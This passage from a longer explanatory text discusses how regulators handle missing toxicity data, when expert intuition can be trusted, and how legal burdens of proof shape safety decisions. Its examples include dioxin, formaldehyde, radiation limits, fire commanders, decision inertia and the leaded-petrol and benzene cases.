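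The remaining check is how soon people would notice a mistake and whether they could correct it. British officials could tell within weeks if infections were rising among vaccinated people and change the schedule, but nobody could shut down *Challenger*'s boosters once NASA had lit them.

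## What do regulators assume when data are missing?

Officials who set a safe limit for a chemical almost always have to extrapolate. Their evidence may come from rats that swallowed large doses or from workers who breathed in far more than the public does. Often they have no evidence at all. A survey that Grandjean cites found that, in the 1980s, 78 per cent of the industrial chemicals produced in the largest amounts lacked even minimal toxicity data. Agencies fill such gaps with *default assumptions*, standing rules that apply until someone produces better data.

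*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report from the US National Research Council, explained why agencies should agree on these rules in advance. Every assessment involves choices that science cannot yet settle, such as which curve to use when estimating the effects of low doses from those of high doses. With written guidelines, an agency makes each choice once instead of reopening it for every substance.

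Agencies can depart from their defaults. In 1994 another National Academies committee, in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, said that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could do so if it had convincing evidence about a particular substance. But the committee warned that without defaults, officials might choose whichever model suited the politics of the case. A strict default also makes missing data a disadvantage for a company that believes its product is safer than the default implies, which gives the company a reason to pay for the research.

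### From an animal dose to a human limit

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a default that regulators still use for most harms other than cancer. Toxicologists find the highest dose that doesn't harm test animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other allows for some people being more sensitive than average.

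Suppose rats show no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The limit for people is then

5 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 mg per kg a day

or 3.5 mg a day for an adult weighing 70 kg. US officials have often assumed that such a person drinks two litres of water a day and gets a fifth of their exposure from it. On those assumptions, the limit for drinking water would be 0.35 mg per litre.

Lehman and Fitzhugh relied largely on judgement, but later research gives some support to the tenfold animal factor. Small animals clear many chemicals faster for their size than people do. If clearance rises with the three-quarter power of body weight, as it roughly does for many substances, the same dose per kilogram exposes a person about four times as heavily as a 250-gram rat. That leaves a factor of 2.5 for any greater sensitivity of human tissue. For a mouse, the difference in exposure is about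 sevenfold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4.

Drug studies suggest that the second factor of ten covers most healthy adults. But it can be too small for newborns, whose livers and kidneys are immature, and for people whose genes make them unusually slow to break down a particular substance.

The starting dose may be a weaker point than either factor. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a study with ten animals at that dose has a 35 per cent chance of finding no harm, and toxicologists would then call the dose a no-effect dose. A company could therefore get a more lenient limit by testing fewer animals. Many agencies now prefer a *benchmark dose*. They fit a curve to all the results and take a low estimate of the dose that would cause a small effect, often defined as harm in 10 per cent of animals. With this method, a small study gives a more uncertain estimate and usually a stricter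 limit.

### The linear no-threshold model

Dividing by safety factors assumes that a low enough dose does no harm. For radiation and many cancer-causing chemicals, regulators assume instead that every dose adds some risk, in proportion to its size:

extra risk = slope × dose

The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no threshold below which the risk is zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted it as a matter of policy in its 1991 radiation standards because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. It acknowledged at the time that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer.

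The best evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Their risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem, twice what US rules allow a nuclear worker in a year. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates makes any effect hard to detect. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, and a common estimate is that each rem adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. Researchers would have to follow about 8 million people exposed to 1 rem, and 8 million similar unexposed people, until they died to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 1-in-20 significance level. At 10 rem, they would need about 80,000 in each group.

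The biological evidence is also inconclusive. Cells repair much of the damage that radiation does to DNA, but the repair can fail, and a single particle track may cause lasting damage. Some petitioners told the NRC in 2015 that low doses are beneficial, but it rejected their petitions in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence. A 2020 analysis that the commission cites concludes that if there is a threshold, it is no higher than 1 rem.

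If a chemical damages DNA directly, or if nobody knows how it causes cancer, EPA normally assumes that the cancer risk falls in proportion to the dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. EPA can instead assume a threshold dose, below which the chemical doesn't cause cancer, when it has good evidence of a mechanism that works only at higher doses.

### Borrowing evidence from similar chemicals

A US company can apply to make a new chemical without having tested its toxicity, and EPA normally has 90 days to review the application. Its staff often have to infer the hazard from tested chemicals with a similar structure, a method called *read-across*.

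The method works best for dioxins. Toxicologists have tested TCDD, the most toxic member of the family, much more thoroughly than the rest, so they rate the others by their potency relative to it. TCDF, a related compound, has a rating of 0.1, so 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of it count as 1 picogram of TCDD. Regulators can then add up the TCDD equivalents of all the compounds in a mixture, which is reasonable because these compounds act on the same receptor in the body.

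Similar structure is a poor guide to toxicity when the body handles two chemicals differently. Benzene causes leukaemia, but scientists have not shown that toluene causes cancer, though it differs from benzene by one small group of atoms. The body breaks that group down first and excretes most of the result harmlessly. Anyone using read-across needs to compare what the chemicals do in the body as well as their structures, as Steel advised for extrapolation in general.

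Regulators can also compare an untested chemical with all the tested ones. In 1996 Ian Munro and colleagues collected the no-effect doses of 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals by structure. In the most worrying group, 95 per cent had no-effect doses above 0.15 mg per kg a day. Dividing that dose by 100 gives 90 micrograms a day for a 60 kg adult. If people will take in less than that of an untested chemical, regulators can usually set it aside without animal tests and spend their time on others. They don't apply this limit to some especially potent types, including dioxins.

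### Nanomaterials

Toxicologists developed these defaults for ordinary chemicals, and several may not hold for engineered nanomaterials. These materials have structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, which can give a familiar substance new properties. Tests of the ordinary form may then not reliably predict the safety of the nanoscale form, even though the two are chemically the same.

Toxicologists normally measure a dose by weight, but they could not be sure that this was the right measure for nanoparticles. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's report, describes experiments from 1990 in which particles of 20 to 30 nanometres inflamed rats' lungs much more than larger particles did. Two years later, researchers found that surface area predicted the harm from titanium dioxide better than weight did. A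 gram of 25-nanometre spheres has ten times the surface area of a gram of 250-nanometre spheres, so a limit by weight could be far too lenient for the smaller ones. But two later studies found no link between surface area and harm.

Exposure was just as uncertain. One estimate put world production of carbon nanotubes at about 900 tonnes in 2003, and another put nanotubes and fibres together at 65 tonnes in 2006. An inventory listed 212 consumer products reported to contain nanomaterials in 2006 and 1,317 in 2011, but not how much nanomaterial they contained.

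Some researchers compared materials by shape instead of chemistry, because carbon nanotubes can resemble asbestos fibres. In a 2008 experiment cited by Hansen and colleagues, long nanotubes, but not short ones, inflamed the lining of mice's body cavities much as long asbestos fibres do. The experiment used very few mice and bypassed the lungs, though later inhalation studies found lung inflammation in rats.

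The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended workplace exposure limits before there was agreement on all this. In 2011 it recommended a limit for ultrafine titanium dioxide of 0.3 mg per cubic metre of air, one-eighth of its limit for larger particles. In 2013 it recommended a single limit for all carbon nanotubes and nanofibres, at the lowest level that laboratories could reliably measure. These limits were new defaults that better data can replace.

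### Decades on dioxin and formaldehyde

Agreeing on defaults does not prevent paralysis if people can reopen the argument whenever a default matters. In the 1980s, Canadian and US regulators both relied on the Dow rat study of dioxin, whose slides pathologists kept recounting. The Canadians divided a no-effect dose by 100 and accepted 10 picograms per kilogram of body weight a day. EPA used a linear model to calculate that a daily dose of about 0.006 picograms per kilogram, less than a thousandth of the Canadian figure, carried a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

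EPA began to reassess dioxin in 1991, after scientists argued that dioxin's action on a receptor implied a threshold. It published a draft in 1994, but its scientific advisers asked for the key chapters to be rewritten. A new draft appeared in 2000. Other federal agencies then wanted the National Academies to review the work, and in 2006 the reviewers told EPA to justify its linear model better and to present a non-linear alternative. In 2012, EPA finished the part on harms other than cancer and set a limit of 0.7 picograms, but it has never finished the part on cancer.

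Formaldehyde, an ingredient of glues, resins and pressed wood, took even longer. EPA began its reassessment in the late 1990s. In 2004 it agreed to wait for an update to a National Cancer Institute study of workers, which was supposed to take about 18 months but did not appear until 2009. EPA released a draft in 2010, and the National Academies criticised its methods the next year. *Formaldehyde Breaks Free from the Shackles of IRIS*, from the American Council on Science and Health, a group that often sides with industry, reports that EPA completed a new draft in 2017, suspended it in 2018, revived it in 2021 and published the final assessment in August 2024.

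Some of these reviews improved the science, but none came with a deadline for EPA to act on what it already knew, and each new draft gave critics something else to dispute.

Protection did not always have to wait for an exact estimate of the cancer risk, however. Known US emissions of dioxins fell by about 90 per cent between 1987 and 2000, largely because regulators made incinerators install better equipment or close. In 2010 Congress set limits on formaldehyde from pressed wood.

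The National Research Council's 2009 report *Science and Decisions* similarly advised EPA to begin an assessment by listing the measures it might take, and then to do only as much analysis as it needed to choose among them. By this test, the shape of dioxin's dose-response curve for cancer mattered little for choosing incinerator filters but much more for deciding how much contaminated soil to dig up, since a stricter limit could multiply the cost.

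The 2009 committee also wanted a clearer rule for replacing defaults. It said EPA should keep a default unless the alternative was clearly superior, and should state in advance what evidence would meet that standard. Companies would then know which studies to pay for, and EPA would know when it had enough evidence to decide.

### Do defaults overstate risk?

Critics have long complained that EPA piles one cautious assumption on another. Fotouhi (2026), EPA's deputy administrator, repeats the complaint in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, a memo to the agency's senior staff.

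The complaint is partly right, because multiplying safety factors makes the total more cautious than each factor alone. Suppose that at each step of an extrapolation a factor of three would be enough half the time and a factor of ten 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the errors follow a lognormal distribution, two factors of ten are enough 99 per cent of the time, and a combined factor of about 50 would be enough 95 per cent of the time. With four steps, the combined factor is 10,000, although about 900 would be enough 95 per cent of the time. EPA's guidance limits the total to 3,000, partly for this reason. As a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out, the agency's cancer risk estimates are also usually upper bounds, so the true risk is probably lower.

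Fotouhi's main example is less convincing. EPA's toxicity value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, is at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the body. But the value corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million, so under the linear model a level 10,000 times higher would carry a risk of about 1 in 100. That may well be too high, but it is not impossible, since about four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point. The memo also says that two of EPA's modelling choices made the value up to five times too strict, which is a much smaller error than the 10,000-fold gap suggests.

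Defaults can also understate risk. *Science and Decisions* pointed out that agencies often treat an untested chemical as if it posed no risk. EPA has also generally assumed in its cancer estimates that all adults are equally susceptible. Radiation regulators assumed that doses below a threshold don't damage the lens of the eye, but more recent evidence suggests that cataracts occur at lower doses than they thought. In 2016, US scientific advisers recommended cutting the yearly limit for workers' eyes from 15 rem to 5, but the NRC considers the findings preliminary and has kept the old limit.

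Grandjean observed that exposure limits have nearly always fallen as evidence grew, which supports the same conclusion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scientists tend to restudy the substances that already worry them. Nobody has checked a representative sample of defaults against good human data, so neither side can show that the defaults err in one direction overall.

Members of the 1994 committee disagreed about what to do. In one appendix to their report, some argued for "plausible conservatism", meaning defaults that are cautious but scientifically credible. In another, others argued that assessors should make fuller use of the science and add fewer cautious value judgements. The second view fits better with the action threshold, which already allows for the greater harm of a missed danger. An official who also exaggerates the probability counts the same caution twice.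 But a best estimate is safe to use only if it comes with a range that reflects the real uncertainty, and if officials do not treat a missing number as zero.

### The defaults in 2026

#### EPA's assessment programme

The dioxin and formaldehyde assessments both came from EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which the agency created in 1985 so that its offices would use consistent toxicity values. In February 2026 the American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, called for eliminating IRIS. In a memo of 27 April, Fotouhi moved the assessment work to the offices that write regulations for air, water, chemicals and waste, and told them to review their past uses of IRIS values. The values remain public but will carry a disclaimer.

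Fotouhi argues that each office knows what its own laws require, and that reconciling IRIS values with those laws has delayed some standards. The change may speed up new assessments, but separate offices could again make different assumptions about the same chemical, which defaults were originally meant to prevent. Even Goldhaber acknowledges this danger in *Adios, IRIS*, published on the American Council on Science and Health's website. The reviews could also take years of staff time. Environmental scientists told ProPublica that the reviews might reopen long-settled standards, such as those for arsenic in drinking water.

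#### Formaldehyde

EPA used the IRIS assessment in a wider evaluation, which found in December 2024 that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers. The agency has kept that finding, but according to its *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, it proposed in December 2025 to base the finding on irritation of the eyes and airways instead, arguing that preventing irritation would also prevent cancer. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports that this would nearly double the acceptable short-term level, to 0.3 parts per million. Public comments closed on 2 February 2026, and the proposal was still a draft in September.

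Animal evidence gives the threshold some support. In a study published in 1983, about 44 per cent of rats that breathed 14.3 parts per million developed nasal cancers. If risk were proportional to dose, about 40 of the roughly 235 rats at 5.6 parts per million would have developed them too, but only two did. None of the rats at 2 parts per million did, although by the 3/*n* rule their risk could still be as high as just over 1 per cent.

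The proposal is harder to defend for leukaemia, which the IRIS assessment also linked to formaldehyde. Nobody has shown how formaldehyde would cause leukaemia, so there is little basis for assuming that the threshold for irritation protects against it. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) objects to dropping the linear cancer estimate. It also objects to removing the factor for differences between people, because the human data are limited.

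#### Radiation

In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. In a rule proposed in July 2026, the commission kept the model because it had found no alternative that was both ready for use and backed by scientific consensus. The rule would also keep the commission's main dose limits but allow more exceptions to them.

The commission proposes to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. It argues that plant operators now treat this as a duty to make every possible reduction, whatever the cost. Fixed dose levels would instead trigger extra precautions as workers approached the limits. The commission expects the whole rule to save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

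The commission has a point about cost, because operators often spend much more than the roughly $5,200 that its own guidance assigns to avoiding one rem to one person. With the estimate of 0.05 percentage points per rem, $5,200 is equivalent to about $10 million for each cancer death prevented. The commission could use that value to define "reasonable" and keep the requirement. The limits alone are not very protective if the linear model is right. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 20 years would increase their risk of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points.

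The commission expects operators to keep doses well below the limits anyway. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported in late July that the US Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA and that the commission planned to finish its own rule in the coming months.

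## When can experience stand in for data?

A regulator can spend years revising a default assumption, but a fire officer may have less than a minute to decide whether a crew should stay in a burning building. Nobody can estimate probabilities in that time, so officers rely on what they have learned from earlier fires. Experience can lead to excellent decisions, but it can also make people more confident without improving their judgment. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that real expertise develops only under certain conditions.

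### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 US fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through the story and looked for every point where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 of these decision points and asked which options the officer had considered at each.

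Officers usually considered only one option, and compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of the decision points. At 127 of the decision points, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They made 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute, and often did not feel they had made a decision.

Klein and his co-authors called this *recognition-primed decision* making. A commander recognises the situation as typical of a certain kind, from cues such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof. The commander then knows what to aim for, what should happen next and what people usually do about it. If there is time, the commander imagines using the usual response in this building. The crew goes ahead if it seems likely to work, but if it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or considers the next most typical response. Because commanders examine options one at a time,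 they nearly always have one ready to use.

Knowing what should happen next also helps commanders notice when they have misread a situation. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

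In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Simon did not explain how people could find a workable option without first listing many, and Klein argued that experience makes their first idea a good one.

Still, a good first idea is not always the best one. Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. He rejected two standard harnesses because his crew would have had to fasten them from the front, and in under a minute he settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear around their waists. The belt was too big for her and she slipped out of it, but firefighters on a ladder below caught her. He realised afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

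The researchers examined how commanders decide but not how often they are right. They relied on the officers' memories and did not formally check whether different people would have classified the decisions the same way. Recognition also had limits. An oil pumping station burned for almost a week, and the local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They made many of their decisions in groups, sometimes over several hours, and eventually brought in consultants.

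### When formulas beat experts

Other psychologists have been much less impressed by experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Klein reviewed both kinds of research together. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein much of his studying its successes.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would do well at college or commit another crime. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information the experts had. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65.

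Experts are less accurate than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then worked out a formula that imitated how that person weighed the 11 test scores. Each formula used only that clinician's own judgement, applied the same way every time, and on new cases it was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

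Experts often don't notice how poorly they are doing. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The political scientist Philip Tetlock later found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

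These findings come mostly from situations in which every clue is weak. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the experts, and Kahneman and Klein point out that no study found clinicians missing a highly reliable clue that a formula had used. A formula also requires many similar past cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. Officials facing a new hazard have none of these, so they can't replace unreliable experts with a formula.

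### How ignoring information can improve accuracy

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can work well because they leave information out. One of these rules, *take the best*, is used to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has more dropouts. The user checks clues in order of reliability, perhaps starting with attendance, and decides by the first one on which the schools differ, ignoring the rest.

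In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 real data sets. They used half of each set to work out which clues mattered and the other half to test the predictions. They compared the rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue its own weight, and with counting the clues in favour of each answer.

| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the original cases | Correct on new cases |
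|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Counting clues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression ranked first on the original cases and last on the new ones. Its weights fit the lasting patterns in a sample, but they also fit chance patterns that do not recur, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*. A simple rule has less to adjust, so it fits fewer of these chance patterns.

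The differences are small, and regression usually does as well as simple rules when there are plenty of data. Simple rules are most useful when past cases are few, which is common in safety decisions. However, this test counted every mistake equally, so anyone who uses a simple rule to detect a hazard also needs to allow for the different consequences of a missed danger and a false alarm.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

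Kahneman and Klein concluded that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its clues to be reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because skilled and unskilled intuitions can feel the same.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses.

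People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

#### A fire, a reactor and a new technology

An ordinary house fire meets both conditions. A commander may have attended hundreds, and usually learns within minutes whether a decision worked. But the same commander may have no useful experience of a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its protection from heat, an example from Kahneman and Klein.

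Nuclear reactors follow well-understood physics, and their operators get plenty of practice at starting them up, shutting them down and dealing with common faults, but almost none at preventing a meltdown. A common safety goal is less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. At that rate, someone who worked at one reactor for 40 years would have a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing a case, and the world's 440 or so reactors would produce one about every 23 years.

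Simulators can supply some of the missing practice, but only for accidents that their designers have thought of. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, which normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water. They had learned in training not to overfill the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. When accidents are this rare, people have to learn from near misses at other sites. Operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, with their reactor at low power, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

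Nobody has experience with a new technology, and feedback on decisions about it may take decades. Long carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres, which was a good reason to test them, but no toxicologist had ever seen how people fared 30 years after inhaling nanotubes. Even long experience doesn't help if the results arrive too late, as they did for the managers of asbestos factories.

Experience is especially misleading about rare disasters because most of the feedback before them is good. Each time people take a dangerous shortcut and nothing happens, they gain another reason to think it is safe, as NASA's managers did when shuttles kept returning with damaged seals.

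Experts may still be good at noticing that something is wrong. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising an unfamiliar situation as a sign of real expertise. If so, engineers who are uneasy because a familiar machine is behaving oddly deserve a hearing, even if they can't quantify the risk. Their assurance that it will be safe in untried conditions deserves much less weight. But their alarms may not usually be right. Klein's interviewers heard about an officer who ordered a crew out just before the floor collapsed, but they didn't count how often officers ordered crews out and the floor held.

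### Information that cannot change the decision

People who lack relevant experience can look for more data, but they often want data that would make no difference. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, studied this with imaginary medical cases. In one, a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease called globoma. Otherwise she has either popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A scan is always positive in patients with popitis and always negative in those with flapemia. In patients with globoma, it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

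Many participants wanted the scan, even if it was expensive. But out of 100 such patients, 80 would have globoma, and 40 of those would test positive. At most 20 others could test positive, so a patient with a positive result would still be at least twice as likely to have globoma as popitis. Likewise, a patient with a negative result would be at least twice as likely to have globoma as flapemia. The scan is tempting because it would answer a real question, but if the three diseases are equally serious, the doctor should treat globoma whatever the result, so the scan has no value of information.

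People will also pay to wait for such information. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had taken a difficult exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, but for $5 they could keep it open for one more day. Of the students told they had passed, 54 per cent bought the holiday, as did 57 per cent of those told they had failed. A third group would not get their results until after the offer expired. Only 32 per cent bought it, and 61 per cent paid the $5 to wait. For most of those who paid, the result probably would not have changed their choice.

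In seven experiments reported in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans found that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones. In one experiment they did so even though waiting cost them money and brought no material benefit. Importance made no difference when one option was clearly better than the rest. People seem to assume that an important decision should take a long time, which may explain why some safety decisions stall even when nobody expects new evidence.

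### Decision inertia

Emergency commanders can't openly put off a decision, since taking charge is their job, but some deliberate until it is too late to act. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, call this *decision inertia*. Commanders keep switching between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them, even though there is no more useful information to find. This happens particularly when every option seems likely to do harm.

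Alison, Power and colleagues, in *Decision inertia* (2015), observed a two-day exercise in which 194 people from 14 British agencies responded to a simulated plane crash over a city. The researchers classified an average of 56 messages per agency as seeking information, 30 as about decisions and 16 as about actions.

Five outside experts identified six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. Two of them, how to share resources and how to sort casualties, had no deadline, involved more than two agencies and came with no clear goal from the senior commanders. On these two issues, the agencies mostly asked about their own staff, equipment and casualty figures. Only 19 and 42 per cent of the messages concerned other agencies, compared with 50 to 78 per cent on the other four issues.

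The pattern is suggestive, but six issues are too few to establish it. The correlation between the number of these obstacles and the number of messages between agencies was −0.54, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 27 per cent of the time. Still, Alison and colleagues write that the obstacles caused decision inertia, though they concede that they cannot show that the lack of a deadline had this effect. They also note that participants may have asked so many questions because they thought the messaging system was meant for that.

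Interviews give a better idea of what commanders are thinking when they hesitate. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* (2017), Power and Alison interviewed 31 British commanders (12 from the police, 15 from fire services and 4 from ambulance services) about a difficult decision that would have been hard to reverse. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid making things worse, and they could imagine terrible results from both acting and waiting. They worried about injuries, and also about lawsuits, public criticism and embarrassment.

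In Power and Alison's interviews, many commanders said that experience and a sense of responsibility helped them act despite their concerns. One police commander said, "I've never been to an incident where I felt I've had enough information." Power and Alison did not count how many commanders raised each concern, so the interviews cannot show which concern causes the most delay.

Being in charge may add to the difficulty. For *Avoidant authority* (2023), researchers gave 234 US soldiers eight scenarios with only bad options and told them to act as either a company commander or a more senior battalion commander. Soldiers assigned the higher rank found the decisions slightly harder, but rank had no clear effect on what they chose. In the military scenarios, soldiers who rated their own power 20 points higher on a 100-point scale had about 15 per cent higher odds of avoiding action. Avoiding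 action may have been the right choice in some scenarios, so this is weak evidence that authority makes decisions worse.

### What helps people decide

In the plane-crash exercise, agencies worked together more effectively when senior commanders gave them a clear goal and put someone in charge. For example, the commanders told the local authority to set up a centre for the people affected, and most of the messages that followed were about getting it done. When the commanders learned that smoke from the crash might be toxic, they asked for updates on its direction and intensity but set no goal for an evacuation.

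Deadlines can also help. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to complete a long questionnaire. Sixty per cent of those with a five-day deadline returned it, compared with 42 per cent of those with three weeks and 25 per cent of those with no deadline. But filling in a questionnaire is much easier than choosing between two harmful options, and time pressure can speed up decisions without making them more accurate. A sensible deadline for a safety decision would fall soon after the last evidence that could change the decision is due, or earlier if waiting that long would do too much harm.

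Kahneman and Klein both recommend the *premortem*, a method Klein devised for finding faults in a plan. Team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down the reasons. Each person then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts, and people tend to think of more problems when they treat failure as certain. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found in a 2010 experiment that premortems reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. They did not test whether the plans then worked better.

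A premortem could make decision inertia worse, because hesitant commanders already have many reasons to fear acting. They would do better to run two premortems, one imagining that they acted and it went badly, and one imagining that they waited and it went badly.

People can also decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Psychologists have studied a similar method, in which people plan what they will do if a particular thing happens. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of these if-then plans and found that they substantially improved people's chances of achieving their goals. Most of the tests concerned personal goals such as exercising, so the method may work less well for a group of officials who disagree.

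In the smoke case, the commanders could have agreed to evacuate the nearest streets if a reading went above a certain level. They could also have agreed what to do if no reading arrived within an hour, so that missing information would not delay the decision further.

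## How much proof does the law require before a regulator acts?

A fire commander can order a crew out of a building on a hunch, but a regulator who restricts a product may have to justify the decision in court. Laws differ in who must produce the evidence and what it must show.

| What the law covers | Who must prove the case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines, United States | Manufacturer | The medicine is safe and effective |
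| Fuel additives, US Clean Air Act of 1970 | Regulator | Emissions "will endanger" public health |
| Workplace chemicals, US law as courts have read it since 1980 | Regulator | A significant risk is more likely than not |
| Chemicals already on sale, US law from 1976 to 2016 | Regulator | The risk is unreasonable, and no less burdensome measure would be adequate |
| Precautionary measures, European Union | Regulator | Scientific data support the suspicion of a risk |
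| Provisional food and farming restrictions, World Trade Organization | Government | The evidence is too thin for a full risk assessment but supports a temporary measure |

If nobody has enough evidence, a new medicine stays off the market. A chemical that is already in use usually stays in use.

### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. In 1973 the EPA ordered them to reduce the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in large amounts and that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, paint and dust, so scientists could not isolate the effect of exhaust fumes. They had no unexposed population for comparison, and they could not ethically poison volunteers.

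Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that the words "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Two of the first three judges to hear the case ruled against EPA. The *Environmental Law Reporter*, in *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, warned that their decision required "a high quantum of proof" and would greatly impede public health regulation.

The full D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it, so a law that guards against danger lets officials act before anyone is hurt. He added that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided", which is also true of the action threshold.

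The court allowed EPA to draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected relationships, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". It also rejected Ethyl's argument that EPA could regulate lead from petrol only if that lead was dangerous by itself. Wright compared the argument to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen.

Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in US petrol fell by about half, partly because newer cars needed unleaded fuel. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent over the same period. This was strong evidence of how much lead from exhaust fumes ended up in people's bodies, which the companies had disputed more than any other point. Scientists could not have obtained this evidence while lead use stayed the same.

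### The benzene case

Four years later, the US Supreme Court set a more demanding standard under a different law. The case concerned benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents. Since 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). By 1976 OSHA's research arm considered it proven that benzene caused leukaemia, but nearly all the evidence came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 ppm.

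A 1977 study seemed to fill this gap. It found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers from two Ohio factories, compared with an expected 1.4. The researchers reported that exposures had generally been no higher than 15 ppm, but they had misread a 1946 document that described the air in one factory as "safe". At that time, officials considered up to 100 ppm safe.

Dow Chemical had better evidence about low exposures. Three of its 594 benzene workers had died of leukaemia, when only 0.2 deaths were expected, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths only about one time in 900. However, all three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens, and none of Dow's more heavily exposed workers had died of leukaemia.

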